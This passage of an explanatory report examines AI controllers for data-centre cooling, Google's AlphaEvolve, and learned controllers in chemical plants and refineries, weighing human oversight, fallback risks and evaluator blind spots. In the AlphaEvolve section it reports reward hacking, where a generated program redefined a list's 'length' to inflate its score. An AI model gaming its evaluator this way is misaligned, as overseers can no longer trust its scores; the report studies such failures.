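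### Whether Google's own system is reinforcement learning

Researchers disagree about whether the cooling system in Google's data centres counts as reinforcement learning. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) presents it as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies the Trane trials as reinforcement learning, but does not classify Google's system that way without a public primary source showing that it uses reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Some of the confusion may come from a separate Google project that controlled fans and water flow on the server floors. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes that project's method as model predictive control with a learned linear model.

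The best public evidence that Google's system used reinforcement learning comes from Luo and colleagues, several of whom worked at DeepMind and Google. They wrote that BCOOLER's core reinforcement-learning algorithm was similar to the one in Google's data centres. The label is therefore probably right, though "similar" leaves room for differences. The method is also close to predictive control. BCOOLER predicts the results of many actions over a short horizon and applies the best, as a predictive controller does, but it also learns from its own actions and sometimes experiments on the live plant. The experiments matter more to an operator than the label does, because they need room for mistakes. Gamble and Gao said that Google's system eliminated low-confidence actions, but they did not mention deliberate experiments.

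### Anticipating heat in AI clusters

Jim Gao, who co-wrote Google's 2018 account, later co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI controllers for data centres. Phaidra now works on clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run AI models. In these clusters, liquid flows close to the chips and carries their heat to a coolant distribution unit, which passes it to the building's water loop.

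Training makes cooling harder because thousands of GPUs work on the same job in step, so their power use can jump from idle to maximum within seconds. The coolant warms in proportion to that power:

temperature rise = power ÷ (flow × heat capacity)

If 2 kilograms of water flow through a 120-kilowatt rack each second, the water warms by 4.3°C at 30 per cent load and by 10°C at 70 per cent. A PID loop responds only after a sensor registers the warmer water. Phaidra (2026) puts this delay at three to five minutes, long enough for GPUs to heat up and automatically slow down to prevent damage. Phaidra's controller, trained by reinforcement learning, reads the rack's electrical power instead. When the power jumps, the controller sends new setpoints to the coolant distribution unit before the heat has fully reached the sensor. Phaidra says this shortens the delay to under 10 seconds.

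Phaidra's *Creating AI agents for gigawatt-scale AI factories with NVIDIA Omniverse DSX Blueprint* (2025) describes how the company trained its cooling controller in a simulation of an NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD, a large packaged cluster of AI computers, and then tested it on production machines running live AI work. In a test that raised the load from 30 to 70 per cent, the controller, trained only in simulation, held the temperature better than a conventional system that experts had tuned. It improved further after several hours of learning on the live equipment.

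In March 2026 Phaidra announced the results of A/B tests with NVIDIA and CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs. The tests ran on a SuperPOD that was training language models and on CoreWeave's own NVIDIA systems. When load rose suddenly, the controller cut temperature overshoot (how far the temperature exceeds its target) by 75 to 80 per cent compared with well-tuned PID control. Phaidra and CoreWeave have since begun extending the controller across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled machines.

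These are the companies' own figures for a product they sell or use, and other accounts from Phaidra give different temperatures. Phaidra's *Orchestrating AI factory cooling at gigawatt scale* (2026) reports that overshoot on a 100-megawatt cluster fell from 3–5°C to less than 0.5°C. Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, says spikes fell from 5–6°C to about 1°C. The figures may describe different sites. More importantly, the March announcement does not give the number of load rises, the length of the tests or the largest overshoot under AI control. Even with an average cut of 80 per cent, an occasional spike could be as large as before, and the largest spike determines how much spare cooling an operator needs.

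It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning and how much from having an earlier signal, because the learned controller was compared only with PID. Engineers have long used feed-forward control, in which a controller acts on a disturbance before its effect appears. A hand-written rule that raised the flow whenever rack power rose might have removed much of the overshoot too.

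Per-step review is unrealistic here because nobody can reliably approve a change that must take effect within ten seconds. The controller also keeps learning on the live system without human intervention, so its behaviour next month may differ from what the companies tested.

Operators don't give AI this much freedom in every task. In October, Salivio (2026) reported in *Phaidra partners Aligned on AI data centre operations* that Aligned Data Centers was installing Prism, another Phaidra product, which reads plant data and advises staff but can't change anything. For coolant leaks, NVIDIA (2026) offers preconfigured policies based on where the leak is and how many devices it affects. These policies can stop workloads and have the building system switch off power circuits and close cooling valves. Fixed rules suit leaks because a controller would have few examples to learn from, and staff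 can read the whole response in advance.

### Results from other groups

Other researchers published work on AI cooling in 2025 and 2026, but little of their evidence comes from live plants, and none of the results below comes from a test of Phaidra's controller. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (Ullah, Begum and Ullah, 2026) classified 28 studies of methods for controlling cooling, scheduling computing work or choosing where and when to run it. Eighteen tested their method only in simulation or on recorded data, two used a test rig or field site, and three reported results from a production facility. A single reader classified the studies from their abstracts, so the exact counts are uncertain. Even so, production results are clearly scarce, and most of them come from operators.

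The savings are also hard to compare. Learned cooling controllers in this set of studies saved roughly 7 to 27 per cent, but the studies used different baselines and included different equipment in the total. None of the 28 control studies accounted for water use, which is a serious gap because a controller can save electricity in the chillers by evaporating more water in the towers.

*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant live result, energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a production data centre. Zhan and colleagues trained their controller offline on recorded data. The savings are of the same order as the Trane results and well below Google's 30 or 40 per cent.

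Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, give a lower estimate in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*. They built a simulation of a real data centre, calibrated it against measurements and trained several controllers in it. The best used 4.09 per cent less cooling energy than a rule-based strategy and kept temperature and humidity within limits throughout. But this saving was simulated, and the simulation's predictions of total cooling power were off by an average of 1.86 per cent. Part of that error probably cancels out when two strategies are compared in the same simulation, but the rest could still be large relative to a 4 per cent saving.

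Public benchmarks may make future claims easier to check. *LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) provides a public simulation of liquid cooling based on Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Anyone can use it to compare learned controllers with conventional ones on the same simulated equipment, from the cooling towers down to valves that serve small groups of servers. It can't test how a controller copes with sensor drift that it doesn't simulate.

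Zhang and colleagues cite an industry survey in which the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operational decisions fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024. They attribute the decline to operators' growing awareness that AI can introduce new points of failure and that its decisions are hard to explain.

### Trading spare cooling for computing

Steadier coolant temperatures let operators keep a smaller safety margin. Suppose GPUs start to slow down when the coolant reaches 50°C. If sudden loads push the temperature 5°C above target, the operator must keep the target at 45°C or below. If a better controller limits the overshoot to 1°C, the operator can raise the target to 49°C. Warmer coolant loses heat to the outside air more easily, so the chillers run less.

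The electricity saved can then power more GPUs. Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure* describes getting more computing from a fixed power supply as perhaps the central economic problem for AI developers, because additional electricity is hard or impossible to obtain. For example, a site with a 100-megawatt supply might use 85 megawatts for computing and 15 for cooling. If warmer coolant cuts cooling to 10 megawatts, the owner can add GPUs until computing uses about 89.5 megawatts and cooling 10.5.

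The site's electricity use has not fallen. Ullah and colleagues would subtract the energy used by any extra computing from the energy saved at constant demand. Here both are 5 megawatts, so the net saving is zero. Google presented its 2018 system as a way to reduce energy use and emissions, whereas the 2026 projects are meant mainly to get more computing from each megawatt.

NVIDIA's MaxLPS design combines coolant at 45°C with software that moves unused power allowances between racks. NVIDIA advertises up to 40 per cent more GPUs on the same site power supply, but acknowledges elsewhere that this figure is a projection for its Rubin chips. In a proof of concept, the cloud company Lambda fitted 19 per cent more GPU capacity into a fixed power budget, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (2026). The gain from warm coolant depends on the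 climate. A site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest weeks, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year.

A smaller margin can be just as safe while the controller works, since a 1°C margin is enough for a 1°C spike. The danger comes when the controller fails and the fallback takes over. With a 49°C target, a fallback PID loop that overshoots by 5°C takes the coolant to 54°C, well past the point where the GPUs slow down. The same fallback was adequate with a 45°C target. Operators can lower the target before a planned switch to the fallback, but a sudden failure gives them no time. The GPUs' self-protection should still prevent most damage, though it would slow the training job.

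Returning permanently to cooler water is also harder once the extra GPUs are installed. At the old ratio of cooling to computing, 89.5 megawatts of computing would need almost 16 megawatts of cooling, bringing the total to about 105 megawatts, more than the 100-megawatt supply. The owner would have to reduce computing to 85 megawatts, and might well hesitate if customers had already paid for the other 4.5.

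MaxLPS depends on software in a similar way. NVIDIA recommends sizing the cooling at each rack for the GPUs' highest power setting, but the building's shared water loop for a lower one. The loop therefore depends on the racks not all running at full power at once, and the software that caps their power responds to emergencies only on a best-effort basis. NVIDIA relies on separate facility controls and electrical safeguards to protect the equipment, so if the software fails, the equipment should shut down before it is damaged.

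Phaidra also says that operators can build less cooling plant because they no longer need extra machines to absorb spikes. But the company's own account is that its 100-megawatt cluster had enough chillers and pumps, which couldn't respond fast enough. Spare chillers are more useful when another chiller breaks down or during a heatwave, and a controller that predicts rack power can't replace them. An operator can lower a temperature target within minutes but may wait months for a chiller that the original design left out.

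## AI that improves the computers it runs on: AlphaEvolve at Google

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent built by Google DeepMind. It searches for better programs, which engineers then decide whether to install, whereas a learned cooling controller adjusts a plant for as long as it is switched on. Google has used AlphaEvolve since at least 2024 on the software that assigns work to its servers, the code that trains its Gemini language models and the design of its AI chips. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to write code, so some of these improvements benefit the models and computers it depends on.

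### How the search works

An engineer starts by supplying two things. One is a working program, with markers around the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The other is an evaluator, code that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the loop that follows:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
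2. A language model proposes changes to the parent, usually as pieces of code to find and replace.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the changes and runs the new program through the evaluator.
4. The new program and its scores go into the database, and the next round begins.

AlphaEvolve uses high-scoring programs as starting points for later rounds, but its database also keeps some variety so that the search doesn't settle on one approach too early. The 2025 version used two Gemini models, a fast one to make many suggestions and a stronger one to make occasional better ones. To save computing, the evaluator can try each candidate on small tests first and drop those that fail before running tests that need more computing.

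Selection adds a lot to what the language model can do alone. When Novikov and colleagues turned it off and gave the model the same starting program every time, the results on two mathematical problems were clearly worse. Selection also limits the harm from bad suggestions, because a program that crashes or scores poorly is unlikely to be used to produce new ones, but it can only remove faults that affect the score.

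### How a job strands memory

Google's scheduling system, Borg, assigns each job to a server. A job needs both processor cores and memory, so a server that runs out of one can't use what it has left of the other. Engineers call this leftover capacity stranded.

Suppose server A has 8 cores and 16 gigabytes (GB) of memory free, while server B has 8 cores and 64 GB free. A job that needs 6 cores and 12 GB would fit on either. If Borg puts it on B, that server has 52 GB left but only 2 cores. The next job needs 6 cores and 48 GB. A has too little memory for it and B has too few cores, although together they have 10 cores and 68 GB free. If the first job had gone to A, both jobs would have fitted.

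AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the servers. Let *c* be the share of a server's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory:

score = −(c + m + c/m + m/c)

Borg gives priority to the server with the highest score. The last two terms add up to 2 when the job takes equal shares of both resources, and to more when the shares differ. On A, the job takes three quarters of both the cores and the memory, which gives a score of −3.5. On B, it takes three quarters of the cores but less than a fifth of the memory, which gives about −5.2. The job therefore goes to A, which leaves B free for the second job.

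### Testing, deployment and the 0.7 per cent

The evaluator was a simulator of Google's data centres that used historical snapshots of jobs and capacity. Engineers tested the winning formula on more recent data that the search had not used. It beat the rule in use at the time, and Google deployed it across all its data centres. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the formula recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. By May 2025 it had been running for more than a year, according to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025).

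In a fleet of a million identical servers, 0.7 per cent would be the capacity of 7,000 servers. Google describes the recovery as continuous, meaning that the same 0.7 per cent stays available from day to day. It does not grow by another 0.7 per cent each year. The recovered capacity is used for extra work, so the figure does not represent a cut in electricity use.

Google gave no margin of error for the figure and didn't explain how it combined processors and memory into one percentage. Its size is still believable. *LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024), a separate Google project, used predictions of how long each virtual machine would run to decide where to put it. This cut stranded processor capacity by about 3 per cent and stranded memory by about 2 per cent. These percentages aren't shares of the whole fleet, so they can't be compared directly with the 0.7 per cent, but they show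 that better placement could still recover capacity in a system that engineers had tuned for years.

### Reviewing the rule but not each decision

People can read the formula before it goes live. It then ranks servers for each job, and nobody approves the placements. Reviewing each one would be impractical because a large data centre has to place new work several times a second.

Novikov and colleagues chose this approach over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. They reported that the code performed better and was easier to understand, debug and predict. For example, a reader can work out within minutes that an empty server with 32 cores and 64 GB would score about −2.4 for the first job above, so the job would go there instead of to server A. But Google wants to keep some servers empty, because very large jobs need them and engineers can update them without disturbing anyone.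 A reviewer could use the simulator to check whether the new rule uses up empty servers.

The simulator matters because reading the formula doesn't show how it will affect millions of jobs. The review can also go out of date, because the formula may work less well as the mix of jobs changes. The formula includes only processors and memory, so it doesn't account for a shortage of anything else.

AlphaEvolve's programs can be much longer than this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months. The programs it wrote were often thousands of lines long, and the mathematicians mostly judged them by score charts and pictures of the output. An engineer reviewing a scheduler of that length would have to rely on tests, much as they would with a neural network.

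Borg also limits the damage a bad formula could do, because the formula only ranks servers that Borg has already found able to run the job. A mistake can waste capacity but can't send a job to a server where it doesn't fit. In the virtual-machine scheduler that Ling and colleagues describe, Borg compares servers on one criterion at a time, moving to the next only to break a tie, and packing is near the end of the list.

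The finished formula doesn't need Gemini, so Borg can keep placing jobs even if every language model at Google is down. The virtual-machine project had to deal explicitly with the risk of Borg depending on a model that could fail. *Solving virtual machine puzzles* (Worah and Maas, 2025) explains that companies commonly run a prediction model on its own servers. Those servers would have depended on Borg while Borg depended on their predictions, so one failure could have brought down both. Google built the model into the Borg program instead. Agents that edit live systems raise a different problem, because they can remove the pause between writing a change and applying it.

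### Gemini's training code and Google's chips

Training a language model consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. Chips do this in smaller blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the tables and the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve searched for a rule for choosing the block size in an important piece of Gemini's training code, called a kernel. The evaluator timed each candidate on Google's own AI chips, tensor processing units (TPUs). Engineers collected table shapes from real use and set half aside for the final test.

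The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent. A 23 per cent increase in speed shortens the kernel's running time by about 19 per cent, so the two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5 per cent of training time. The rule only changes how the chip divides up the multiplication, so a poor choice would slow training but not make the answer wrong.

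AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel for FlashAttention, a method of running a central part of language models, by 32 per cent. The kernel runs on GPUs when a finished model is in use. AlphaEvolve edited the kernel's instructions directly, so a mistake could have corrupted the output. The evaluator compared every candidate with the original on random inputs, and experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs.

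AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from the description of a TPU arithmetic circuit. Chip designers checked that the circuit still worked, and Google put the change into a forthcoming TPU. Novikov and colleagues noted that tools used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement. The finished chip might therefore have been just as good without AlphaEvolve, although catching the waste earlier can save engineers time.

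### The May 2026 update

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in TPU design. The agent had taken two days instead of months to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small store of fast memory. In Spanner, Google's large database system, it had reduced the extra data written to storage for each request by 20 per cent. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, praised a counterintuitive circuit that had gone into the next TPUs, but the update gave no figures for its size or power use.

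The update also covered electricity grids. The AC optimal power flow problem is to work out how much each generator should produce, and at what voltage, to meet demand as cheaply as possible. A solution is feasible if it obeys the physics of alternating current and keeps every line and generator within its limits. Google had trained a neural network to produce solutions, but only 14 per cent of them were feasible. With AlphaEvolve's help, the figure rose to over 88 per cent.

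That leaves up to 12 per cent of solutions that another program must repair or replace before use. A feasible solution may also be expensive, and the update did not give the costs or the size of the grids. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind wrote in a company blog post that the work had shown potential to stabilise power grids "in simulations". The result concerns a planning tool and doesn't show that AlphaEvolve can run a grid.

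### One-off gains and a compounding loop

Novikov and colleagues described the faster kernel as a case of Gemini optimising its own training. This is accurate, since Gemini models proposed the code that now helps train later Gemini models, but people still chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and approved the result. Whether such improvements can lead to further improvements is a separate question.

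The new kernel gives a one-off gain. If a training run took 100 days before, it takes 99 with the new kernel, and later runs of the same kind also take 99. The kernel now accounts for only about 4 per cent of training time, so speeding it up further could save at most that much.

In a compounding loop, each gain helps to produce the next. Suppose the first round saves *g* per cent and every later round saves *r* times as much as the one before. For small savings and *r* below 1, the total approaches

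g ÷ (1 − r)

If the first saving is 1 per cent and *r* is one half, the total never exceeds 2 per cent. Gains stay the same size only if *r* is 1, and grow only if it is higher. Engineers can also find a new 1 per cent every few months by applying AlphaEvolve to one component after another. On a chart, that would look like compounding even if the earlier savings had contributed nothing to the later ones.

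A better Gemini should make AlphaEvolve better, because AlphaEvolve did worse on a matrix-multiplication problem with a small language model alone than with its usual pair of models. But cutting training time by 1 per cent improves the next Gemini only slightly. The time saved for engineers may matter more. Novikov and colleagues reported that work on the kernel fell from several months to days, though the public announcement said it fell from weeks to days. They also suggested training future models on what AlphaEvolve had learned to do, which would link the two more directly. In 2025 they called the gains moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

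Google has since made a stronger claim. *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, covers a *Financial Times* interview with Koray Kavukcuoglu, the new head of Google DeepMind. He attributed part of Gemini 4's jump in quality and a faster pace of releases to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. He also credited investments from six or seven months earlier, and did not explain how the self-improvement worked. His account suggests that AI now contributes more to Google's models than it did in 2025, but *r* can't be estimated from it. A direct test would be to run AlphaEvolve on the same new problems with two versions of Gemini, one trained with AlphaEvolve's earlier discoveries and one without.

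### What the evaluator leaves out

AlphaEvolve optimises for whatever its evaluator measures. Suppose the evaluator scores a scheduling rule only on stranded capacity, and a payment service runs ten copies of its program so that it can survive a power failure. If all ten fit neatly into one rack of servers, a rule that puts them there would get an excellent score, because the simulator never cuts the power to a rack. The first real power failure there would take down the whole service. Borg has separate criteria that spread copies out so that one failure is less likely to stop them all. Google's formula therefore doesn't have to account for this risk, but if a search rewrote the whole scheduler, its evaluator would have to test for it.

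Scheduling can become unfair in the same way. Small jobs fit easily into gaps, so a rule could keep the servers busy by always letting them in first. A job that needs half a server might then wait for days even as total use improved.

Karimi, Bostandoost and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *Robustness Starts with the Objective*. They used a different search system, with Claude Opus 5 as its language model, to write rules for admitting requests to a batch of work on a GPU. The existing rule admitted requests in order of arrival. When the evaluator scored average performance, the new rules admitted about 30 per cent more value on recorded requests from Microsoft's cloud. But the new rules did worse than the existing one on 7.5 per cent of the request streams, most of them short. They turned away low-value requests to wait for better ones, and in a short stream the better ones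 never came. Adding harder examples to the search didn't solve the problem, because the evaluator still averaged the losses with the gains.

The researchers then changed the score. For each stream, they calculated how much worse the new rule did than the old one, and set the search to minimise the average over the worst 5 per cent of streams. The resulting rules did worse than the old one on fewer than one stream in 10,000. Protecting the short streams reduced the average gain by more than half, to about 12 per cent. This method protects only against harm that the evaluator measures. If the simulation never includes a rack losing power, even the worst 5 per cent of results will not show that harm.

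A candidate program can also raise its score by exploiting the evaluator's code, which researchers call reward hacking. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the evaluator has to run the program. Bäuerle and colleagues describe a program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Google had added an AI reviewer that looked for known tricks before each search, but new ones still appeared often. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by Google researchers who used AlphaEvolve in safety work, recommends starting with short searches and tracking measures that the search isn't trying to improve. For a scheduler, those could include the longest wait for a large job and the number of services that would fail if a single rack did.

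Google's cloud customers can now choose such measures too. In July 2026 the company opened AlphaEvolve to all of them (Beyer, 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*), and each customer supplies the starting program and the goals. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) had already suggested using it to balance load on electricity grids. A utility that scored candidates only on cost could get a readable program that keeps costs low but leaves no spare generation for when a power station fails.

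## Learned controllers in chemical plants and refineries

In January 2022 a controller trained by reinforcement learning took over valves on a distillation column at a chemical plant in Japan. The plant then belonged to JSR and passed that April to ENEOS Materials, which makes synthetic rubber. Yokogawa, a supplier of industrial control systems, built the controller. It set the valve openings directly, whereas BCOOLER, the cooling controller that DeepMind tested with Trane, chose temperatures and flows for the building's own controls to carry out.

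### A column that operators ran by hand

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Heat at the bottom turns part of the mixture into vapour, which rises and carries off more of the substance with the lower boiling point. The two substances in this column had similar boiling points, so the heat had to stay within a narrow range. Too little would leave some of the lower-boiling substance in the liquid at the bottom, while too much would drive the other substance up with the vapour and lower the liquid level.

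Another aim was to heat the column with as much waste heat as possible, and rain or snow could suddenly cool the air and upset the balance. According to Yokogawa (2022), neither PID control nor advanced process control (model-based control that sends setpoints to PID loops) could run this part of the plant. Operators judged the valve openings and entered them by hand, day and night. The companies reported no trial of a newly designed predictive controller on the same column, so one might also have worked.

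### Training and checking the controller

Yokogawa developed the learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in 2018. Its main attraction is that it needs few trials. It reached stable control of simulated distillation in about 30 rounds of learning, according to *Smart control, real impact* (2025), by Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues at Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC.

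For the JSR column, the engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller there. They then gave it recorded data to see whether it stayed stable and what it would have done when problems arose. Next, they gave it live data and had experienced operators judge its instructions before connecting it to the valves. The whole project, including the 35-day test, took a year and a half.

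These checks can catch a clearly bad instruction, but they can't show what effect a reasonable-looking one would have had. The recorded data contain only the column's response to the operators' valve settings. If the controller would have opened a valve further, only the simulator can predict the result, so the first real test of the controller's own decisions took place on the running column. Donepudi and colleagues describe a newer procedure in which software builds the simulator from two years of plant data. This simulator should match the real equipment more closely in ordinary conditions, but two years of data may include few extreme conditions.

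### Thirty-five days, then a year

The first test ran for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. The products met the plant's standards, and staff only had to monitor the column. The test resumed after a scheduled maintenance shutdown, and by March 2023 it had covered almost a year, with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C. ENEOS Materials then adopted the controller permanently. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the same trained model stayed in use after the plant modified some equipment during the shutdown, but does not say what changed.

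The longer test matters because the first one took place entirely in winter. The longer test also produced the project's best-known figure, a 40 per cent cut in steam compared with manual control. ENEOS Materials and Yokogawa measured this themselves, and the baseline was the steam the plant had previously used to maintain the liquid level. Since the controller made more use of waste heat, the total heat entering the column may have fallen much less. For example, if the column needs 10 units of heat and operators took 5 from waste heat and 5 from steam, a controller that takes 7 from waste heat needs only 3 from steam. Steam use falls by 40 per cent, but the column uses as much heat as before.

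That would still be a saving, because the plant burns fuel to make steam and would otherwise throw the waste heat away. But the comparison was with an earlier period, so differences in production or in the supply of waste heat could account for some of the saving. The companies could have alternated the AI with manual control, as Trane alternated its two controllers, though operators would have had to go back to entering valve settings.

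### What the safety equipment still did

The controller worked through the plant's existing control system, with its interlocks in place. An interlock blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, it might keep a heater off while the column is empty. The control system worked with separate emergency shutdown and fire protection equipment. The engineers planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned.

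A year without trouble is weak evidence of how well these arrangements would work together in an emergency. If a dangerous fault occurs on average once in ten years, there is a 90 per cent chance of seeing none in any one year, whether a person or an AI runs the valves. The companies also did not publish how many times an interlock had stopped one of the AI's actions, which would have helped to show how much of the good record was due to the controller and how much to the equipment around it.

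If the AI is switched off, an operator has to enter the valve settings, because this column had no automatic control that worked. A data centre, by contrast, can return to automatic rules. Yokogawa counts the end of round-the-clock manual control as a safety benefit because it removes a source of stress and mistakes. But operators also lose practice, and after several years the people on shift may never have run the column by hand in a snowstorm.

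### Several controllers at Fadhili

In October 2025 Yokogawa announced a larger application of the same algorithm at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Several learned controllers there jointly run the removal of acid gases. In this process, a liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from raw natural gas. Steam then heats the liquid to drive out those gases so that the plant can reuse the liquid.

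The controllers have to coordinate because the flow of amine and the supply of steam both affect how clean the gas is. Suppose one controller sets the flow and another sets the steam. Either could cut its own supply a little to save money, and the gas would stay clean. If both did so at once, the gas could fail its purity limit. Yokogawa did not explain in its announcement how the controllers avoid this.

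Yokogawa trained the controllers in a simulator and connected them to the plant's control system so that the system's safety functions still applied. It introduced them in three phases, adding more sections each time, until they controlled the core of the process. Phasing lets staff see the effect of one set of changes before they add the next. It could also have provided a useful comparison at each phase, but the company published only combined results. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less amine and steam and about 5 per cent less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. The company called these results initial, said a detailed evaluation was still under way, and did not state the period or the baseline.

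The ENEOS and Fadhili cases make it credible that a learned controller can run a difficult process for months while staff only watch, but they don't show that any US plant has let one do so.

### Big West Oil in Utah

The best-described US case is a refinery in North Salt Lake City that can process 36,000 barrels of crude oil a day. Its owner, Big West Oil, uses controllers from Imubit, a company that sells AI for industrial plants. Travis Legrande of Big West and Mitchell McCloud of Imubit described the project in the refining magazine PTQ (2025). Buenemann, a marketing manager at Imubit, gave a second account, based on a webinar with Legrande.

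The AI works on three pieces of equipment. The catalytic cracker breaks heavy oil into lighter products, such as petrol, inside a vertical pipe called a riser. The debutaniser is a tower that separates the lightest of those products from the petrol. The diesel stripper is another tower, which removes light material from diesel.

| Equipment | What the AI moves | Earlier practice | Reported result |
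|---|---|---|---|
| Debutaniser | Heat at the bottom and temperature at the top, together | One change, then a wait of a few hours | 2 per cent more throughput |
| Catalytic cracker | Riser temperature, in small continuous steps | A change about once a week | 0.6 per cent more liquid product at first |
| Diesel stripper | Heating at the bottom and conditions at the top, together | A wide margin above the quality limit | A narrower margin and more diesel |

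Imubit first trains a neural network on the refinery's records to predict how the equipment responds. A second network, the controller, then trains on that model through hundreds of thousands of simulated runs. This works only if the records contain changes to learn from. Big West's data storage had compressed away much of the detail, so the refinery had to change how it stored data before the project could go ahead. The other obstacle is that people seldom change some settings, such as the riser's. One change a week gives about 250 in five years, and many of those would have been small. BCOOLER had the same problem with cooling settings, and experimented on the live plant. Imubit's controller instead tries unfamiliar settings in simulation, where a mistake does no harm but the predictions may be wrong.

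Once trained, the controller runs on a computer at the refinery, isolated from the cloud copy that engineers use for development. It sits above the existing controls. Imubit's *Customers and results* describes how its controllers send setpoints minute by minute to a plant's advanced process control or, where there is none, to the distributed control system, which runs the ordinary loops. Plant engineers define the operating envelope, and operators can take over at any time. At Big West, operators also learned to set constraints and targets for the AI.

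Operators supervise these controllers as a "human on the loop" rather than reviewing each step, though at the start they can compare the AI's choices with their own. Imubit's controllers begin in an advisory mode and only afterwards send their setpoints directly, according to a 2026 article in PTQ. Big West began with a simple model of the debutaniser so that operators could understand its moves.

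The refinery and Imubit produced the results together and compared them with the refinery's own past performance. A change in the crude oil could cause or hide gains as small as 2 or 0.6 per cent. Something similar seems to have hidden part of the gain at the catalytic cracker, where the extra yield shrank after changes elsewhere in the refinery altered its feed. The team retrained the model on data from the new feed. Buenemann wrote that the team was confident the gains would return, but gave no later figure. A controller on one column in Japan kept working after maintenance, while one in Utah became less effective when its raw material changed. Two cases are not enough to show how often such controllers need retraining.

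Operators can switch the AI off, which also affects the figures. Buenemann says its use is well above a target of 85 per cent, presumably of the time. If operators switch it off mainly in difficult conditions, an average taken while it was on would exclude the hours when it might have performed worst.

### How running closer to a limit makes money

Diesel must meet a minimum flash point, the temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to catch fire. Leaving more light material in the diesel lowers the flash point but gives the refinery more diesel to sell. Big West therefore earns most when the flash point is just above the limit. Its laboratory measured the flash point only three or four times a day, so operators went six to eight hours at a time without knowing its exact value. To be safe, they aimed several degrees higher than necessary.

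The margin they need depends on how much the flash point varies:

margin = *z* × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the flash point around its target, and *z* depends on how often the refinery will accept diesel below the limit. If the variation follows a bell curve and *z* is 2, the flash point falls below the limit about 2.3 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 2.5°F, the refinery then needs a margin of 5°F. If continuous estimates and steadier control cut the standard deviation to 1.5°F, it can reduce the margin to 3°F at the same risk. These standard deviations are invented, but the margins match Buenemann's account of Big West going from 5 degrees to 3. Legrande and McCloud give a wider original margin of 5 to 10°F and a larger cut of 4 to 5°F.

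So far the refinery has gained diesel without selling more bad batches. As with warmer coolant in a data centre, the loss appears when the AI stops running. If the variation returns to 2.5°F and the target stays where it is, the diesel's flash point will fall below the limit about 12 per cent of the time, five times as often as before. An error in the AI's estimate of the flash point would also matter more. If the estimate is 4°F too high, the true flash point would be 1°F above the limit with the old margin, but 1°F below it with the new one until the next laboratory result.

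Bad diesel can be reprocessed, but running closer to other limits leaves operators less time to respond to a fault. A distillation tower, for example, floods when rising vapour stops the liquid from flowing down, and separation then collapses. If a tower floods at 100 per cent load and a fault raises the load by one percentage point a minute, operators have ten minutes to respond when the tower starts at 90 per cent, but only three when it starts at 97 per cent. If the same fault can trip a safety instrumented system, the trip point stays where its designers set it, so the equipment should remain protected, but the plant will reach that point sooner and probably more often.

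The debutaniser at Big West is a partial exception, because it already ran near or beyond its flooding point under manual control. Better coordination of heat and temperature may have made flooding rarer even as throughput rose. An owner can also keep some of the benefit of steadier control as reserve. In the diesel example, a margin of 4°F would bring in half the extra revenue and still make bad batches rarer than before. The people who set the limits decide how much reserve to keep, and an optimiser will normally operate right up to those limits.

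Imubit advertises an average gain of 25 cents a barrel in refining, which would be about $3.3 million a year for a plant of Big West's size running at full capacity. Honeywell, another supplier of control systems, puts the average cost of an unplanned outage at over $2 million. On those two suppliers' figures, one extra outage a year would cancel more than half the gain. According to another article in PTQ (2025), advanced control pays by reducing variation and operating closer to constraints, but it needs continuing maintenance to do so safely.

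### Honeywell's agents at Borouge

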